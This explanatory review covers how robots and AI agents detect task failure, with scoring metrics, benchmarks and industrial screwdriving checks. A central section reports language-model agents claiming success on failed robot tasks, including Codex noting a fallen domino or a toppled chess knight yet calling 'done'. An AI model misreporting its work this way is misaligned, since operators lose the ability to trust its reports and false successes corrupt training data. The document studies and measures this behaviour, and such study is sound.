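# How robots detect that a task has failed, and why they report success when it has

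## What counts as failure, and how detection is scored

Robot failure detection means working out whether a robot's attempt at a physical task achieved its intended result. The evidence can come from force and touch sensors, cameras, or signals inside the robot's control software. People can judge attempts by watching them, but a single robot-learning experiment can produce thousands. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that research groups increasingly have an AI model judge the attempts and then treat its answer as the truth.

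A robot arm might be programmed to move a vial from a bench into a rack. The arm moves above the vial, descends, closes its gripper, lifts, travels to the rack, opens the gripper and backs away. Every joint reaches its programmed positions, but the gripper closes a centimeter to one side of the vial, so the vial never leaves the bench. If the program checks only that the last motion has finished, it reports "completed."

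The command was to move the vial. The vial didn't move, but the robot reported success. The report matched the command because neither depended on where the vial was. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI systems that act in the physical world, draws a finer version of this distinction for software that directs robots remotely. The software makes a plan for what should happen, sends the site a request to do it, and gets a confirmation that the site accepted the request. Only an identified, timestamped physical measurement counts as a fact. For example, deciding to close a valve doesn't close it, and even a "completed" message from the actuator may need a sensor reading to support it.

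### When an attempt has failed

Calling the vial attempt a failure requires a success criterion, a condition the world must meet for the task to count as done. *Physical AI* gives one for this task. After the gripper has released and retreated, sensors must show the right vial in the destination slot, an empty source position, and a gripper that no longer holds the vial. "Target pose reached" is only an intermediate state. The arm that missed its vial meets only the last of the three conditions, because its gripper is empty, so a final check of the gripper alone would have passed the attempt.

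The same scheme has a separate status for unknown outcomes. If the network drops after the robot has placed the vial but before the result arrives, the supervising software has no evidence of either success or failure. Retrying without checking could make the robot grab at an empty fixture or move a second vial. Most detection research omits this status and classifies each outcome as either a success or a failure.

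Many of the robots in that research run on a policy, a learned controller that turns observations, and often an instruction, into robot actions. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video with text and answers in text. A policy built on a VLM is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). Policies often predict a short sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk, and then execute it. A rollout is one complete recorded attempt at a task.

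Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, turns the success criterion into a formula. Each rollout $\tau$ has a return $R(\tau)$, the sum of the rewards collected along it, and a limit of $H$ time steps. The policy has failed if the return is still below a success threshold when the limit runs out:

$$R(\tau_H) < R_{\text{success}}$$

In the simplest case, the robot receives a reward of 1 once the task is complete and the threshold is 1, so failure means not finishing in time. A robot that drops a cup still succeeds if it picks the cup up again and finishes within the limit, but it fails if it needs one more second. In one set of bin-picking rollouts that Navasardyan and colleagues use, 61 of the 67 failures are timeouts.

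Someone also has to decide how good a result must be to count as a success. One dataset in *FailBench* has operator ratings from 0 to 9, where 0 is a robot fault and 1 is a completed motion that missed the goal. The benchmark counts both as failures and ratings of 2 or higher as successes. Another dataset has a "suboptimal" tier, which the benchmark excludes. Agia describes a robot that closes a box but damages its lids in the process. The formula counts this as a success unless the reward accounts for the lids' condition.

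A step check tests whether a single action had its intended physical effect, for example whether the gripper is holding an object after a grasp. The arm that missed its vial would have failed this check before it moved toward the rack.

Long tasks are where step checks earn their keep. *Physical AI* works through a task of 50 independent steps, each with a 98% chance of success. The whole sequence then succeeds only about 36% of the time ($0.98^{50}$). Now let the robot detect 90% of failed steps and recover from 80% of those it detects. Each step ends well with probability

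$$0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.9944$$

and the whole task succeeds about 76% of the time. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that steps fail independently and that recovery leaves no hidden damage. Real robots break both assumptions, for example when one bad camera calibration spoils every grasp.

### Wrong plan or failed execution

The vial attempt was an execution failure because the robot chose the right action but the action didn't have its intended effect. In a planning failure, the robot chooses the wrong action, and carrying it out well can't fix that. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM, *Guardian*, to detect both kinds of failure. They define a planning error as breaking a task into subtasks incorrectly, and an execution error as failing to complete a subtask. Their planning errors include a missing subtask, subtasks in the wrong order and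 subtasks that contradict each other. Their execution errors include a gripper that is in the right position but doesn't close, and a gripper that closes in slightly the wrong place.

"Wrong object manipulated" appears on both lists. Suppose the instruction was to pick up the red block. If the plan named the blue block, the error was in the plan. If the plan named the red block but the arm took the blue one, the error was in execution. A recording of the arm looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart also requires the plan.

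Detecting planning and execution failures also requires different evidence. *Guardian* checks a plan before the robot moves, using the instruction, the proposed subtasks and one view of the scene. It checks execution with a visual step check, comparing images from before and after a subtask. If either check detects a failure, the system replans or runs the motion again.

Navasardyan and colleagues restrict their benchmark to execution failures, arguing that pooling them with planning failures would average an unsolved problem with a nearly solved one. The *Guardian* results partly support this. On a set of real attempts by a UR5 arm, the model correctly judged 89% of plans and 77% of executions, as the argument predicts. On RoboFail, an older set, it correctly judged 70% of plans and 86% of executions, though that set has just 30 planning cases. It makes sense to score the two separately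 whichever is harder.

### Judges and monitors

Detectors also differ in when they produce a result. An outcome judge classifies an attempt as a success or failure after it ends. A runtime monitor scores the attempt as it runs and can raise an alarm before it ends.

Researchers use outcome judges in several ways, and the same mistake does different damage in each:

- As a reward. The policy practices, and the judge's verdict determines which behavior training reinforces. If the judge wrongly accepts some kind of failure, training can push the policy toward exactly that failure.
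- As a filter on training data. The team keeps the attempts that passed and trains a policy to imitate them. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, describes what a false success does here: it enters the training set as a good example, and nothing in the data marks it as one that ended badly.
- To rank policies by how often they succeed. A ranking can survive a judge that is too lenient, provided it is equally lenient toward every policy.
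- To decide whether the robot should try again.

A runtime monitor detects failures so that the system can respond. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible responses as stopping, recovering, replanning and escalating, for instance to a stronger policy. *RoboMonitor* (2026) tested a monitor on a real packing task over 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failure events, the robot recovered from 13 of those, and the system finished 35 trials. None of the recoveries were needless, but with only 40 trials, the true rate of needless recoveries could still be several percent.

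Navasardyan and colleagues instead separate detectors that need access to the policy's internals from those that need only a recording. The two distinctions usually group detectors the same way, but one of Agia's monitors shows a VLM the video so far while the robot is still moving, without any access to the policy.

### The four outcomes

Scoring a detector requires a convention about what it is looking for. Here failure is the positive class, as it is in Agia's definitions, so a "true positive" is a failed attempt that set off an alarm. (If a paper treats success as positive, its precision and recall describe something else.)

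*FRAMES* (2026) describes a system that monitors a humanoid robot as it moves about and handles objects, and gives counts from 50 failed and 50 successful trials.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt failed | Caught failure (true positive): 48 | Missed failure (false negative): 2 |
| Attempt succeeded | False alarm (false positive): 4 | Passed success (true negative): 46 |

The usual measures all come from these four cells.

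| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures caught (recall, true positive rate) | 48 of 50 failures | 96% |
| False-alarm rate (false positive rate) | 4 of 50 successes | 8% |
| Precision: share of alarms that were right | 48 of 52 alarms | 92% |
| Plain accuracy | 94 of 100 trials | 94% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed | (0.96 + 0.92) / 2 | 0.94 |

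Plain and balanced accuracy are equal here only because the trials split evenly. Suppose a test set has 80 failures and 20 successes, and the detector answers "failure" every time. It catches all 80 failures and passes none of the 20 successes. Its plain accuracy and precision are both 80%, and its recall is 100%. Its balanced accuracy is (1.00 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.50, the same as guessing.

RoboFAC-7B, a VLM trained specifically on robot failures, had a reported accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues ran it on 30 failures and 30 successes, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53. They then reweighted its accuracy on each group to match the original mix of 960 failures and 244 successes and got 81.1%, almost exactly the published figure. The published accuracy therefore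 seems to reflect the share of failures in the test set more than the detector's ability to tell failures from successes.

When most attempts succeed, plain accuracy is distorted in the opposite direction. Agia gave VLMs a single current image of a robot closing a box, and one of them, GPT-4o, declared failure on every rollout, for a plain accuracy of 0.29. Its balanced accuracy would again be 0.50, because always declaring failure gives that score whatever the proportion of successes.

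Balanced accuracy requires both successful and failed attempts. One slice of *FailBench* has 30 failures and no successes, and RoboFAC-7B scores 1.00 on it by labelling every attempt a failure. The benchmark reports recall for that slice and excludes the slice from its averages.

A false success claim is a report of completion when the success criterion does not hold. It also differs from a missed failure, since a robot with no detector, such as the vial robot, can still make a false claim. When a judge's verdict becomes the robot's report, each missed failure becomes a false claim, but the percentages still differ. On the set of 80 failures and 20 successes, a judge that is right on 90% of each would miss 8 failures and pass 18 successes. It would miss 10% of failures, but 8 of its 26 success reports, or 31%, would be false. A false-claim rate is therefore ambiguous unless it is stated as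 a share of failures or of success reports.

### Scores without a threshold

Many detectors output a failure score, such as 0.7, and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success.

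For example, a detector might score two failures at 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. That gives six failure-success pairs. The failure at 0.9 outranks all three successes and the failure at 0.4 outranks two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1.00.

A monitor can have a high AUROC but poor precision. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tested monitors on OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, and scored individual time steps inside failed attempts. When something blocked part of the camera's view, one monitor reached an AUROC of 0.972, but its AUPRC, which summarizes precision across the range of recall, was only 0.352. This gap is typical when positives are rare, because even a small false-alarm rate across many ordinary steps can produce more false alarms than true ones.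 When the researchers shifted the colors of the image instead, none of the 100 attempts failed, so AUROC was undefined.

Small test sets also make detection scores uncertain. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for a monitor on a physical robot, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00. The monitor had at most 14 failures per task to learn from.

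### When the alarm comes

None of these measures shows whether the alarm came early enough to be useful. An alarm raised after a fragile vial has broken is accurate but too late to save it. Agia counts a failure as caught if the monitor raises an alarm at any step of the rollout, and defines detection time as the step of the earliest alarm. Because time is counted from the start of the attempt, researchers don't have to mark when each failure began. *Physical AI* instead calls for measuring the time from the first detectable deviation to the robot's protective response, including delays from sensing, computing and braking. That is harder to measure but closer to what an operator cares about.

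Alarms can also be suspiciously early. In the simulated tests in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, every monitor compared on one suite of tasks had an AUROC of 1.00. On that suite and one other, a monitor that read the policy's raw internal activations raised alarms sooner than one that used named features drawn from those activations. But 29 to 38% of the first monitor's alarms came before the failure had begun according to the simulator, compared with 7 to 21% of the second's. An alarm before the onset might be a real forecast, or it might be a reaction to something incidental, such as a scene layout that happens to be associated with failure. Both count equally towards AUROC.

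Some failures can't be prevented, however early the alarm comes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of a simulated robot at intervals during 66 failed attempts, then restarted it many times from those points. They called a point recoverable if a cautious estimate put the robot's chance of finishing from there at 50% or more. Such a point existed in 14 of the 66 attempts when the policy carried on, and in 34 when a scripted recovery move was also available. In the other 32, even a perfect monitor could only have stopped the robot sooner.

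## How robots come to report success that did not happen

When a robot has no outcome judge or runtime monitor, the software driving it still reports how the task went. Depending on the design, it sends this report when a motion ends, a timer runs out, a learned signal fires, or a language model outputs a command to stop. Any of these can happen when the success criterion hasn't been met.

### What triggers the report

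The vial robot ran a scripted skill, which returns "done" to the program that called it once the joint readings match the last target position. The skill doesn't measure the vial, and the motion planner may leave it out too. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot interface built for language models. The interface's planner checks that the arm won't hit itself, but its model of the scene omits the table and everything on it. A motion can therefore complete with the object in the wrong place. In 122 of the benchmark's 491 failed attempts, the arm reached the right region, but the required change to the object either didn't happen or didn't last.

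A skill can return more useful information than "done." For example, the same interface reports the gap between the fingers after the gripper closes and whether the fingers are touching anything. Those readings are enough for a step check that the gripper is holding something, but they don't identify the object, so the check would still pass if the gripper held the wrong vial.

Other robots run a policy that produces one action chunk after another and has no output that means "finished." Something outside the policy, often a timer, has to stop it. If the surrounding program moves on to the next step when the timer runs out, it is treating the timeout as success. The timer gives the same signal whether a cup is in place, on the floor or still where it started. It can also let the policy keep moving long enough after a success to knock the cup over.

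Simulated tests can hide this problem. A simulator has the position of every object, so it can check the success criterion at every step and count the task as a success the first time the criterion is met. A high score under this rule is no evidence that a policy can stop at the right moment. RoboTwin 2.0, the simulation suite that CodeActionBench is built on, uses this rule. Lyu and colleagues instead score 21 of their 25 tasks on the final state, so an agent that finishes one of those tasks and then disturbs the result fails.

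One way to let a policy decide when to stop is to train it to output the probability that the attempt should end now. Developers can train this output on demonstrations by labeling the last few steps 1 and all earlier steps 0, and the robot stops when the probability passes a threshold. This teaches the policy what the end of a demonstration looks like. If every demonstration succeeded, every ending in the training data also showed a completed task, so the policy can predict the label from anything typical of an ending, such as a withdrawn arm and an open gripper. The vial robot's failed attempt ends in exactly that pose. To learn to distinguish success from failure, the policy would need examples of failed attempts that ended the same way.

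In the fourth design, a general-purpose language model operates the robot by calling tools, which are functions that move the arm, fetch a camera image or measure a distance. The model calls each tool by generating text in a set format. One tool ends the task, and when the model calls it, the software around the model (the harness) records the result. This design ought to give the best reports because the model can compare the images with the instruction, but nothing forces it to do so before it ends the task. The call depends on everything in the model's context, including its plan and its earlier descriptions of its progress.

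### How often agents claim success on failed tasks

Researchers can measure the problem directly in language-model agents by logging each claim and comparing it with the true state of the world. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) did this on 30 simulated tasks, from the Tower of Hanoi to folding a T-shirt. It tested two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent used 13 interfaces, some of which accepted only joint angles or small movements, while others offered whole skills such as "pick." The agent either issued one action at a time or wrote short programs.

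An episode ended only when the agent called a "done" tool or a separate "give up" tool, or ran out of turns or time, even if it had already reached the goal. The real outcome was then computed from the simulator's logs and never shown to the agent. The claim rates below come from one test layout per task.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
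| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |

The last two rows show the same false claims as percentages of different totals. With 30 tasks and 13 interfaces, each agent ran 390 episodes. The percentages therefore imply that Claude Code made 96 false claims of success, out of 369 claims and 117 failures, and that Codex made 78, out of 358 claims and 110 failures. These counts also imply that both agents claimed success every time they succeeded.

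A completion claim from either agent is therefore weak evidence of success. Claude Code succeeded in 70% of all episodes and in 74% of those where it claimed success. For Codex, the figures are 72% and 78%. If the agents' claims were scored as judgments of whether the task succeeded, Claude Code would have a balanced accuracy of 0.59 and Codex 0.65. Even these scores are generous, because they count running out of time as detecting a failure. The absence of a claim was far more informative, because every episode that ended without one had failed.

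### Most of the failures were visible

To test whether the agents could see that they had failed, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh context, the instruction, the task's hint and the last camera images the agent had received before calling "done." This judge recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It also accepted 95.4% and 98.7% of their true completions, respectively.

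Those figures cover 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues dropped six because a final image often can't show whether the robot succeeded, for example in playing the right tune, and the judge rejected many successful attempts at those tasks. They also dropped a seventh task that neither agent had solved. The result therefore applies to tasks whose outcome is visible at the end.

The Codex comparison is more informative because Codex runs the same model as the judge, GPT-6 Astra. Claude Code runs a different model, so the judge may just have been better at reading images. When GPT-6 Astra judged images it had already received while running in Codex, it reached the opposite conclusion about four times out of five. As the judge, it had no history of attempting the task, and its only job was to decide whether the task had succeeded. The experiment doesn't show which of these two differences mattered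 more.

The agents also made most of these claims without another observation (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex). They had current images, because the harness returns new ones after every reply that moves an arm, but a careful person would have looked again before reporting success.

Sometimes an agent detected the failure and claimed success anyway. In one simulated task, Codex had to stand dominoes in a chain between a pendulum and a bell. Its closing message mentioned that a blue domino had fallen during handling, but still described the chain as placed. The fresh judge gave that domino as the reason the chain couldn't work. In a chess task, Codex wrote that the knight was lying on its side and that it had disturbed two pawns, then called "done." Either message would have given a human reader reason to check, but a program that registered only the tool call would have logged both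 attempts as successes.

### The dominoes on a real robot

The claim rates above all come from simulation, but robots also reported false successes on hardware. Bai and colleagues ran 650 episodes on a physical Franka arm, with a human operator judging the outcomes. In one version of the domino task, Claude Code wrote a program that placed three dominoes without checking their spacing, then declared the task complete. In a recorded attempt on the first layout, it finished after 5 replies, and the chain broke at the first domino. When it had to take one action at a time on that layout, it took 27 replies, and the whole chain fell as intended.

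On the five tasks run both in simulation and on the robot, Claude Code succeeded in 90.0% of simulated episodes with programs and 66.7% with single actions. On the physical arm, it succeeded in 36.0% with programs and 42.0% with single actions. Real grasps slip, and the two cameras' position estimates for the same object sometimes differed by 1.5 cm. Many of the successful attempts involved placing an object, inspecting it and nudging it into position. An agent that works this way also sees the result before reporting it.

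### Why checking each action barely helped

An obvious remedy is to check each step. Bai and colleagues wrote checks for grasping and placing that used only robot readings and camera measurements. The checks matched 88.6% of 149 human-verified labels, with higher agreement on grasps (97.3%) than on placements (80.0%). They then compared three versions of the skill-based interfaces, running 60 simulated episodes with each. The counts in the last column are calculated from their percentages.

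| Version | Task success | Failed episodes claimed complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 73.3% | 87.5% (14 of 16) |
| Report failed actions to the agent | 73.3% | 81.2% (13 of 16) |
| Report them and retry automatically | 66.7% | 75.0% (15 of 20) |

Reporting failed actions reduced the number of false claims of success by one. Adding automatic retries further lowered the percentage of failed episodes that were reported as successes, but the number of false claims rose because more episodes failed. Only 2 of 32 corrections turned a failed grasp into a successful one. These samples are too small to show that retries do harm, but the results give little reason to expect much benefit.

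Even a perfect check of each step can miss a failed task. An agent can grasp every domino and stand it up, yet leave two of them too far apart. Each action had its intended effect, but the task also depended on the spacing between dominoes, which no single action was responsible for. The earlier estimate of how much step checks help over 50 steps assumed that a task succeeds whenever all its steps do. Tasks like this one also need a check of the finished arrangement.

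### Lower rates, and different denominators

Other simulated benchmarks give very different figures, partly because they count different things. In CodeActionBench, Lyu and colleagues ran nine combinations of model and harness on 25 two-armed tasks, with three attempts at each. The agent's "done" tool includes a true-or-false success claim. The instructions tell the agent to call the tool when the task is complete or when it can't proceed, so ending an attempt is not itself a claim of success.

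Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboARCade*, instead counted false claims of success on individual subtasks, such as closing a machine's lid or turning its knob. They counted a claim as false if the agent ended the episode or moved on to the next subtask before meeting the success criterion. They calculated the percentage from a total that includes successful subtasks, so it is lower than a share of failures would be.

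| Benchmark | Agent | False success claims | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUIBench | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 82.1% | failed episodes |
| RUIBench | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 70.9% | failed episodes |
| CodeActionBench | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 15.0% (3 of 20) | failed attempts |
| CodeActionBench | Claude Opus 5, shared harness | 34.2% (13 of 38) | failed attempts |
| CodeActionBench | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.8% (11 of 41) | failed attempts |
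| RoboARCade | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 24% | attempted subtasks |
| RoboARCade | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 39% | attempted subtasks |

The RoboARCade rows are for the benchmark's richer visual interface. With that interface, GPT-6 Astra got stuck on about 40% of the subtasks it attempted because of a poor approach or poor precision, and on a few percent more because it misread the scene. If all its false claims of success were on those subtasks, it claimed success on somewhat more than half of its failures, which would be between its results on the other two benchmarks.

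Some of the false claims of success in RoboARCade may be near misses that an agent had little chance of recognizing. Agents can't see the success criteria, and one beam has to land within 0.6 mm sideways of its target. Other claims are plainly wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 reported that "the nut is lying flat around the peg base" in a trial where the part never reached its place.

### Why the same model gets such different rates

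GPT-6 Astra, run in Codex at high reasoning effort on both RUIBench and CodeActionBench, claimed success on 71% of its failures in one benchmark and 15% (3 of 20) in the other. Twenty failures is a small sample, but the 95% interval for the lower rate is about 5% to 36%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Overall task difficulty doesn't explain it either, because GPT-6 Astra succeeded about as often in the RUIBench episodes behind the claim rates (72%) as in its CodeActionBench attempts (73%). Differences in the kind of failure may explain some of its false claims. Several RUIBench tasks have rules about how to reach the goal, such as lifting only one shell to find a coin, so an agent can end with the right objects in the right places and still fail. But the fresh judge spotted so many of the false claims from the final images that such failures can't account for most of them.

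Difficulty matters a great deal for a different number, the share of success reports that are false. If an agent succeeds with probability $s$, claims every success, and claims a fraction $f$ of its failures, that share is

$$\frac{f(1-s)}{s+f(1-s)}$$

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simulated robot tasks with unusual rules, such as an arbitrary stacking order, and a tool for declaring completion. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only about 26% of runs. If it reported failed runs as successes at the same rate as in RUIBench, two-thirds of its success reports on tasks that hard would be false. At its CodeActionBench rate, 30% would be. An agent's success reports become much less trustworthy on harder tasks, even if it is no more likely to report a failed run as a success.

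Misunderstanding the task is not the main problem either. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of questions about the robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of the tasks involving those rules. In RoboARCade, agents misread the scene in 2 to 6% of attempted subtasks.

Step limits distort the rates, especially for weaker models, because an agent that hits a limit is stopped before it can make a false claim. Across all nine CodeActionBench configurations, 345 of the 491 failed attempts ended without any claim, and 74 of the other 146 ended with a claim of success. Claude Sonnet 5 made one false success claim in 73 failures, but it left 70 of its 75 attempts without a claim, nearly all because it hit a limit. Limits also explain the apparent gap between the two Claude Opus 5 configurations. Among failed attempts that ended in a claim, the false share is 48% for both (13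 of 27 and 11 of 23). Limits can't explain GPT-6 Astra's low rate, because only 3 of its 20 failures ended without a claim. Even if it had falsely claimed success in all three, its rate would have been 30%.

The interface has a measurable but smaller effect. On three types of RUIBench interface, Claude Code claimed success on 71.1% of its failures when it issued single actions and 86.4% when it wrote programs. But it failed less often with programs, so its false claims fell from 27 to 19, or from 34% to 22% of its completion claims. Writing programs doesn't by itself lead to false claims. GPT-6 Astra sent 92.6% of its tool calls in CodeActionBench as programs. In RoboARCade, the richer visual interface cut false claims by only 4 points for GPT-6 Astra and 5 for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with plain color and depth images.

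Telling an agent to check its work doesn't stop it from falsely reporting success, and neither does showing it how to do the task. The RoboARCade prompt tells the agent to inspect the scene before making the call that ends the episode, and warns that this call is final. The 24% and 39% come from agents given this prompt. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a recording of a successful attempt on five tasks, its average score rose from 53.5% to 73.0%, but it still falsely declared success in 12 of 50 trials, the same number as without the recording.

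The remaining difference is how an agent reports failure. RUIBench and CodeActionBench both allow it to give up, but in RUIBench, an agent that has finished moving and doubts it succeeded must choose a different tool, one that abandons the task. In CodeActionBench, the agent calls the same tool either way and enters "true" or "false." It therefore has to judge whether it succeeded when it stops, much as the fresh judge was instructed to do. With that tool, Codex could have followed its note about the fallen domino by entering "false." RoboARCade's prompt includes no way to report failure, so a stuck agent can only keep trying or submit what it has.

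This is the most plausible explanation of the gap, but it is still a guess. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, cameras and feedback, and neither tested the effect of changing only the ending tool. Rerunning Bai and colleagues' tasks with a true-or-false field on the "done" call would be an easy way to test it.

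## How industrial robot cells check each step

A factory robot can also complete its programmed motion and leave the job undone. Engineers therefore add a measurement to each important step in a factory cell, the enclosed station where a robot repeats one job. The cell reads a signal that the step should have changed, such as the torque on a screw, and compares the reading with an acceptance window, the range in which good parts fall. If the reading is outside the window, a rule determines what the cell does next, such as retrying the step, sending the part to a reject bin, or stopping and calling an operator.

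### Torque and angle

Screwdriving is a good example because it is common and well studied. *Detecting Faults during Automatic Screwdriving* (2021) reports that 58% of US assembly plants do it. An electric screwdriver can measure its torque (how hard it is turning the screw) and the total angle it has turned.

*A Survey of Automated Threaded Fastening* (Jia, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) describes how torque changes with angle as a screw goes in. First, the screw's thread engages the thread in the hole. The screw then runs down at a fairly steady torque until its head touches the part. Torque starts to climb as the head pulls the parts together, then rises linearly once they are tight, until the controller stops the motor.

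Suppose, with illustrative numbers throughout, that a screw takes about five turns, or 1,800°, to tighten. The controller stops tightening when the torque reaches 2.0 newton-meters (Nm), or at 2,000° if the torque never gets that high. It accepts the result if the final torque is between 1.8 and 2.2 Nm and the final angle is between 1,700° and 1,900°.

| Screw | Final torque | Final angle | Result |
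|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0 Nm | 1,810° | Accept |
| Cross-threaded | 2.0 Nm | 540° | Reject: reached the torque too early |
| Stripped | 0.6 Nm | 2,000° | Reject: turned past the angle window without reaching the torque |

A cross-threaded screw goes in at a tilt and binds against the thread in the hole. Its final torque is correct, so a cell that checked only torque would pass it. A stripped thread no longer grips, so the screw keeps turning. A screwdriver that had failed to pick up a screw would give much the same reading, so the cell can detect a fault without identifying it.

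*Improving Failure Prediction in Aircraft Fastener Assembly Using Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that a positioning error, a cross-thread and a missing bolt each need a different recovery. Retrying makes sense if the bolt was missing, but cross-threading may already have ruined the hole. According to Jia and colleagues, the detection methods of the time couldn't catch crossed threads before they damaged the parts.

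Real screwdriving programs have more stages. *PyScrew* (West and Deuse, 2025) describes one that joins the plastic housing of a control unit for electric-car motors. The screwdriver turns slowly for the first 100° to find the hole, then quickly to 1,400°, with a torque limit of 1.2 Nm in both phases to catch a jammed screw. It then turns more slowly until the torque reaches 1.1 Nm, and slows again to reach the target of 1.4 Nm. The controller passes the screw if it completed all four phases, ended between 1.2 and 1.6 Nm, turned no more than 2,000° in total and had the expected torque slope in each phase.

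Even then, the screwdriver hasn't measured what the joint needs, which is clamping force, the force holding the parts together. Jia and colleagues relate it to torque by

$$T = K D F$$

where $T$ is the torque, $D$ the screw's diameter, $F$ the clamping force and $K$ a factor that depends heavily on friction. For example, 10 Nm on an 8 mm screw with $K = 0.2$ gives a clamping force of 6,250 newtons. If the surfaces are drier and $K$ is 0.3, the same torque gives about 4,170 newtons, a third less. Jia and colleagues report that controlling torque alone can leave the clamping force off by as much as 50%. Turning the screw through a set angle once it is snug, while monitoring torque, can cut the error to about 15%.

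### Force, vacuum and presence

A press that pushes a cylindrical part into a hole can use the same kind of check, with force instead of torque and distance instead of angle. *causalAssembly* (2023), which generates realistic assembly-line data, records the position at which the force first rises and the force needed to reach the final position. A force that rises too early suggests the part has caught on the edge of the hole. If the part reaches its final position with too little force, the fit is probably loose.

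*Adaptive Compliant Robot Control with Failure Recovery for Object Press-Fitting* (2023) describes a robot arm that pushes cartons into a container. An attempt counts as successful only if the gripper gets within a set distance of its goal and the pushing force reaches a threshold. Both checks are needed because a carton jammed against the container's rim could produce enough force, and the gripper could reach its goal while the carton still sits loosely.

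A suction gripper pumps air out from under a cup. When the cup seals against a part, the pressure inside drops, and the cell treats a low enough pressure as a successful pick. If the pressure rises again during the move, the part has probably come loose. The threshold depends on the part, because porous cardboard leaks more air than smooth plastic. A good seal doesn't identify the part, and neither does the gap between the fingers of a finger gripper.

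Part-presence sensors detect whether anything is there, for example with a light beam that the part interrupts. They are cheap and catch missing parts, which force signals can miss. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to flag force and motion readings unlike those from good runs. On a screwing task, its AUROC was 0.97 for a misaligned screwdriver and 0.96 for a blocked hole, but only 0.52 for a missing screw, barely better than guessing. A presence sensor where the robot picks up its screws would have been a far simpler way to detect a missing screw.

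An end-of-line test checks the finished product, for instance by pumping air into a sealed housing and looking for a pressure drop. It can catch faults that don't come from any single step, like the bad spacing in the domino task. But a fault found this late is harder to trace and more expensive to fix, so factories also check individual steps.

### Setting the windows

Jia and colleagues call the most common approach the teach method. An engineer records several correct insertions, stores their average as the reference curve and sets limits around it. The cell then compares every new curve with the reference.

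This requires independent proof that the reference parts were good. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (2025) describes the process for crimping, where a press squeezes a metal terminal around a wire. Engineers first validate the reference curve with destructive tests. The monitoring system then divides each new force curve into zones and compares the area under each zone with the reference. An expert can often work out the cause of a fault from which zone went outside its limits.

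Known bad parts show how far the limits can safely stretch. To make some, West and Deuse put glue on screw tips, drilled out holes and oiled the plastic. Good and bad readings often overlap, so any window involves a trade. Suppose the final angle of good screws has a standard deviation of 20°, and one kind of bad screw ends 100° higher on average with the same spread. If both follow a normal distribution, the trade looks like this:

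| Window around the good average | Good screws rejected | Bad screws passed | Products stopped, with 20 good screws each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±40° | 4.6% | 0.1% | 61% |
| ±60° | 0.3% | 2.3% | 5% |

The narrower window catches nearly every bad screw but stops most good products. West and Deuse, in *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning Approaches for Anomaly Detection* (2024), consider passing a bad joint the worse error, though rejecting a good one still costs money for inspection and rework.

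How serious a faulty joint is depends on what it holds together. Jia and colleagues describe three classes of joint common in car production, which are safety-related, reliability-related and standard. The German guideline VDI/VDE 2862 sorts joints in cars into categories and, according to its publisher DIN Media, sets minimum requirements for tools and error detection in each. VDI's *Minimum requirements for application of fastening systems and tools* (2015) sets out fastening classes and tool requirements for plant construction and mechanical engineering.

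The tool's precision also limits how narrow a useful window can be. Jia and colleagues give an accuracy of ±1 to 5% for electric tools with closed-loop torque control, but at best ±20% for impact tools, which turn the screw with small hammer blows. ISO's *Rotary tools for threaded fasteners* (2017) specifies a laboratory test of how consistently a tool delivers torque and how precisely it measures that torque. A tool can do well on that test and still drive a screw into a stripped hole, so each joint needs its own check.

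### How many faults these checks catch

In 2018, Jia and colleagues found that most of the more advanced methods, such as neural networks, had success rates of around 90% or better at recognizing failure types, and one reached 97%. They judged this too low for real assembly lines, since a phone factory might drive billions of screws. Fastening suppliers still mostly used the teach method.

Later results look better, but some of the accuracy figures are hard to interpret. In their review, West and Deuse report 99% accuracy for a detector that Ribeiro and colleagues tested on 6,088 good runs and 74 faulty ones. A detector that passed every screw would score 98.8%. Sakamoto and colleagues (2023) have stronger evidence for one kind of fault, screws that hit the bottom of the hole. They reported almost no false alarms or misses on 300 good and 100 faulty runs. Even with no misses in 100 faulty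 runs, the true miss rate could still be about 3%.

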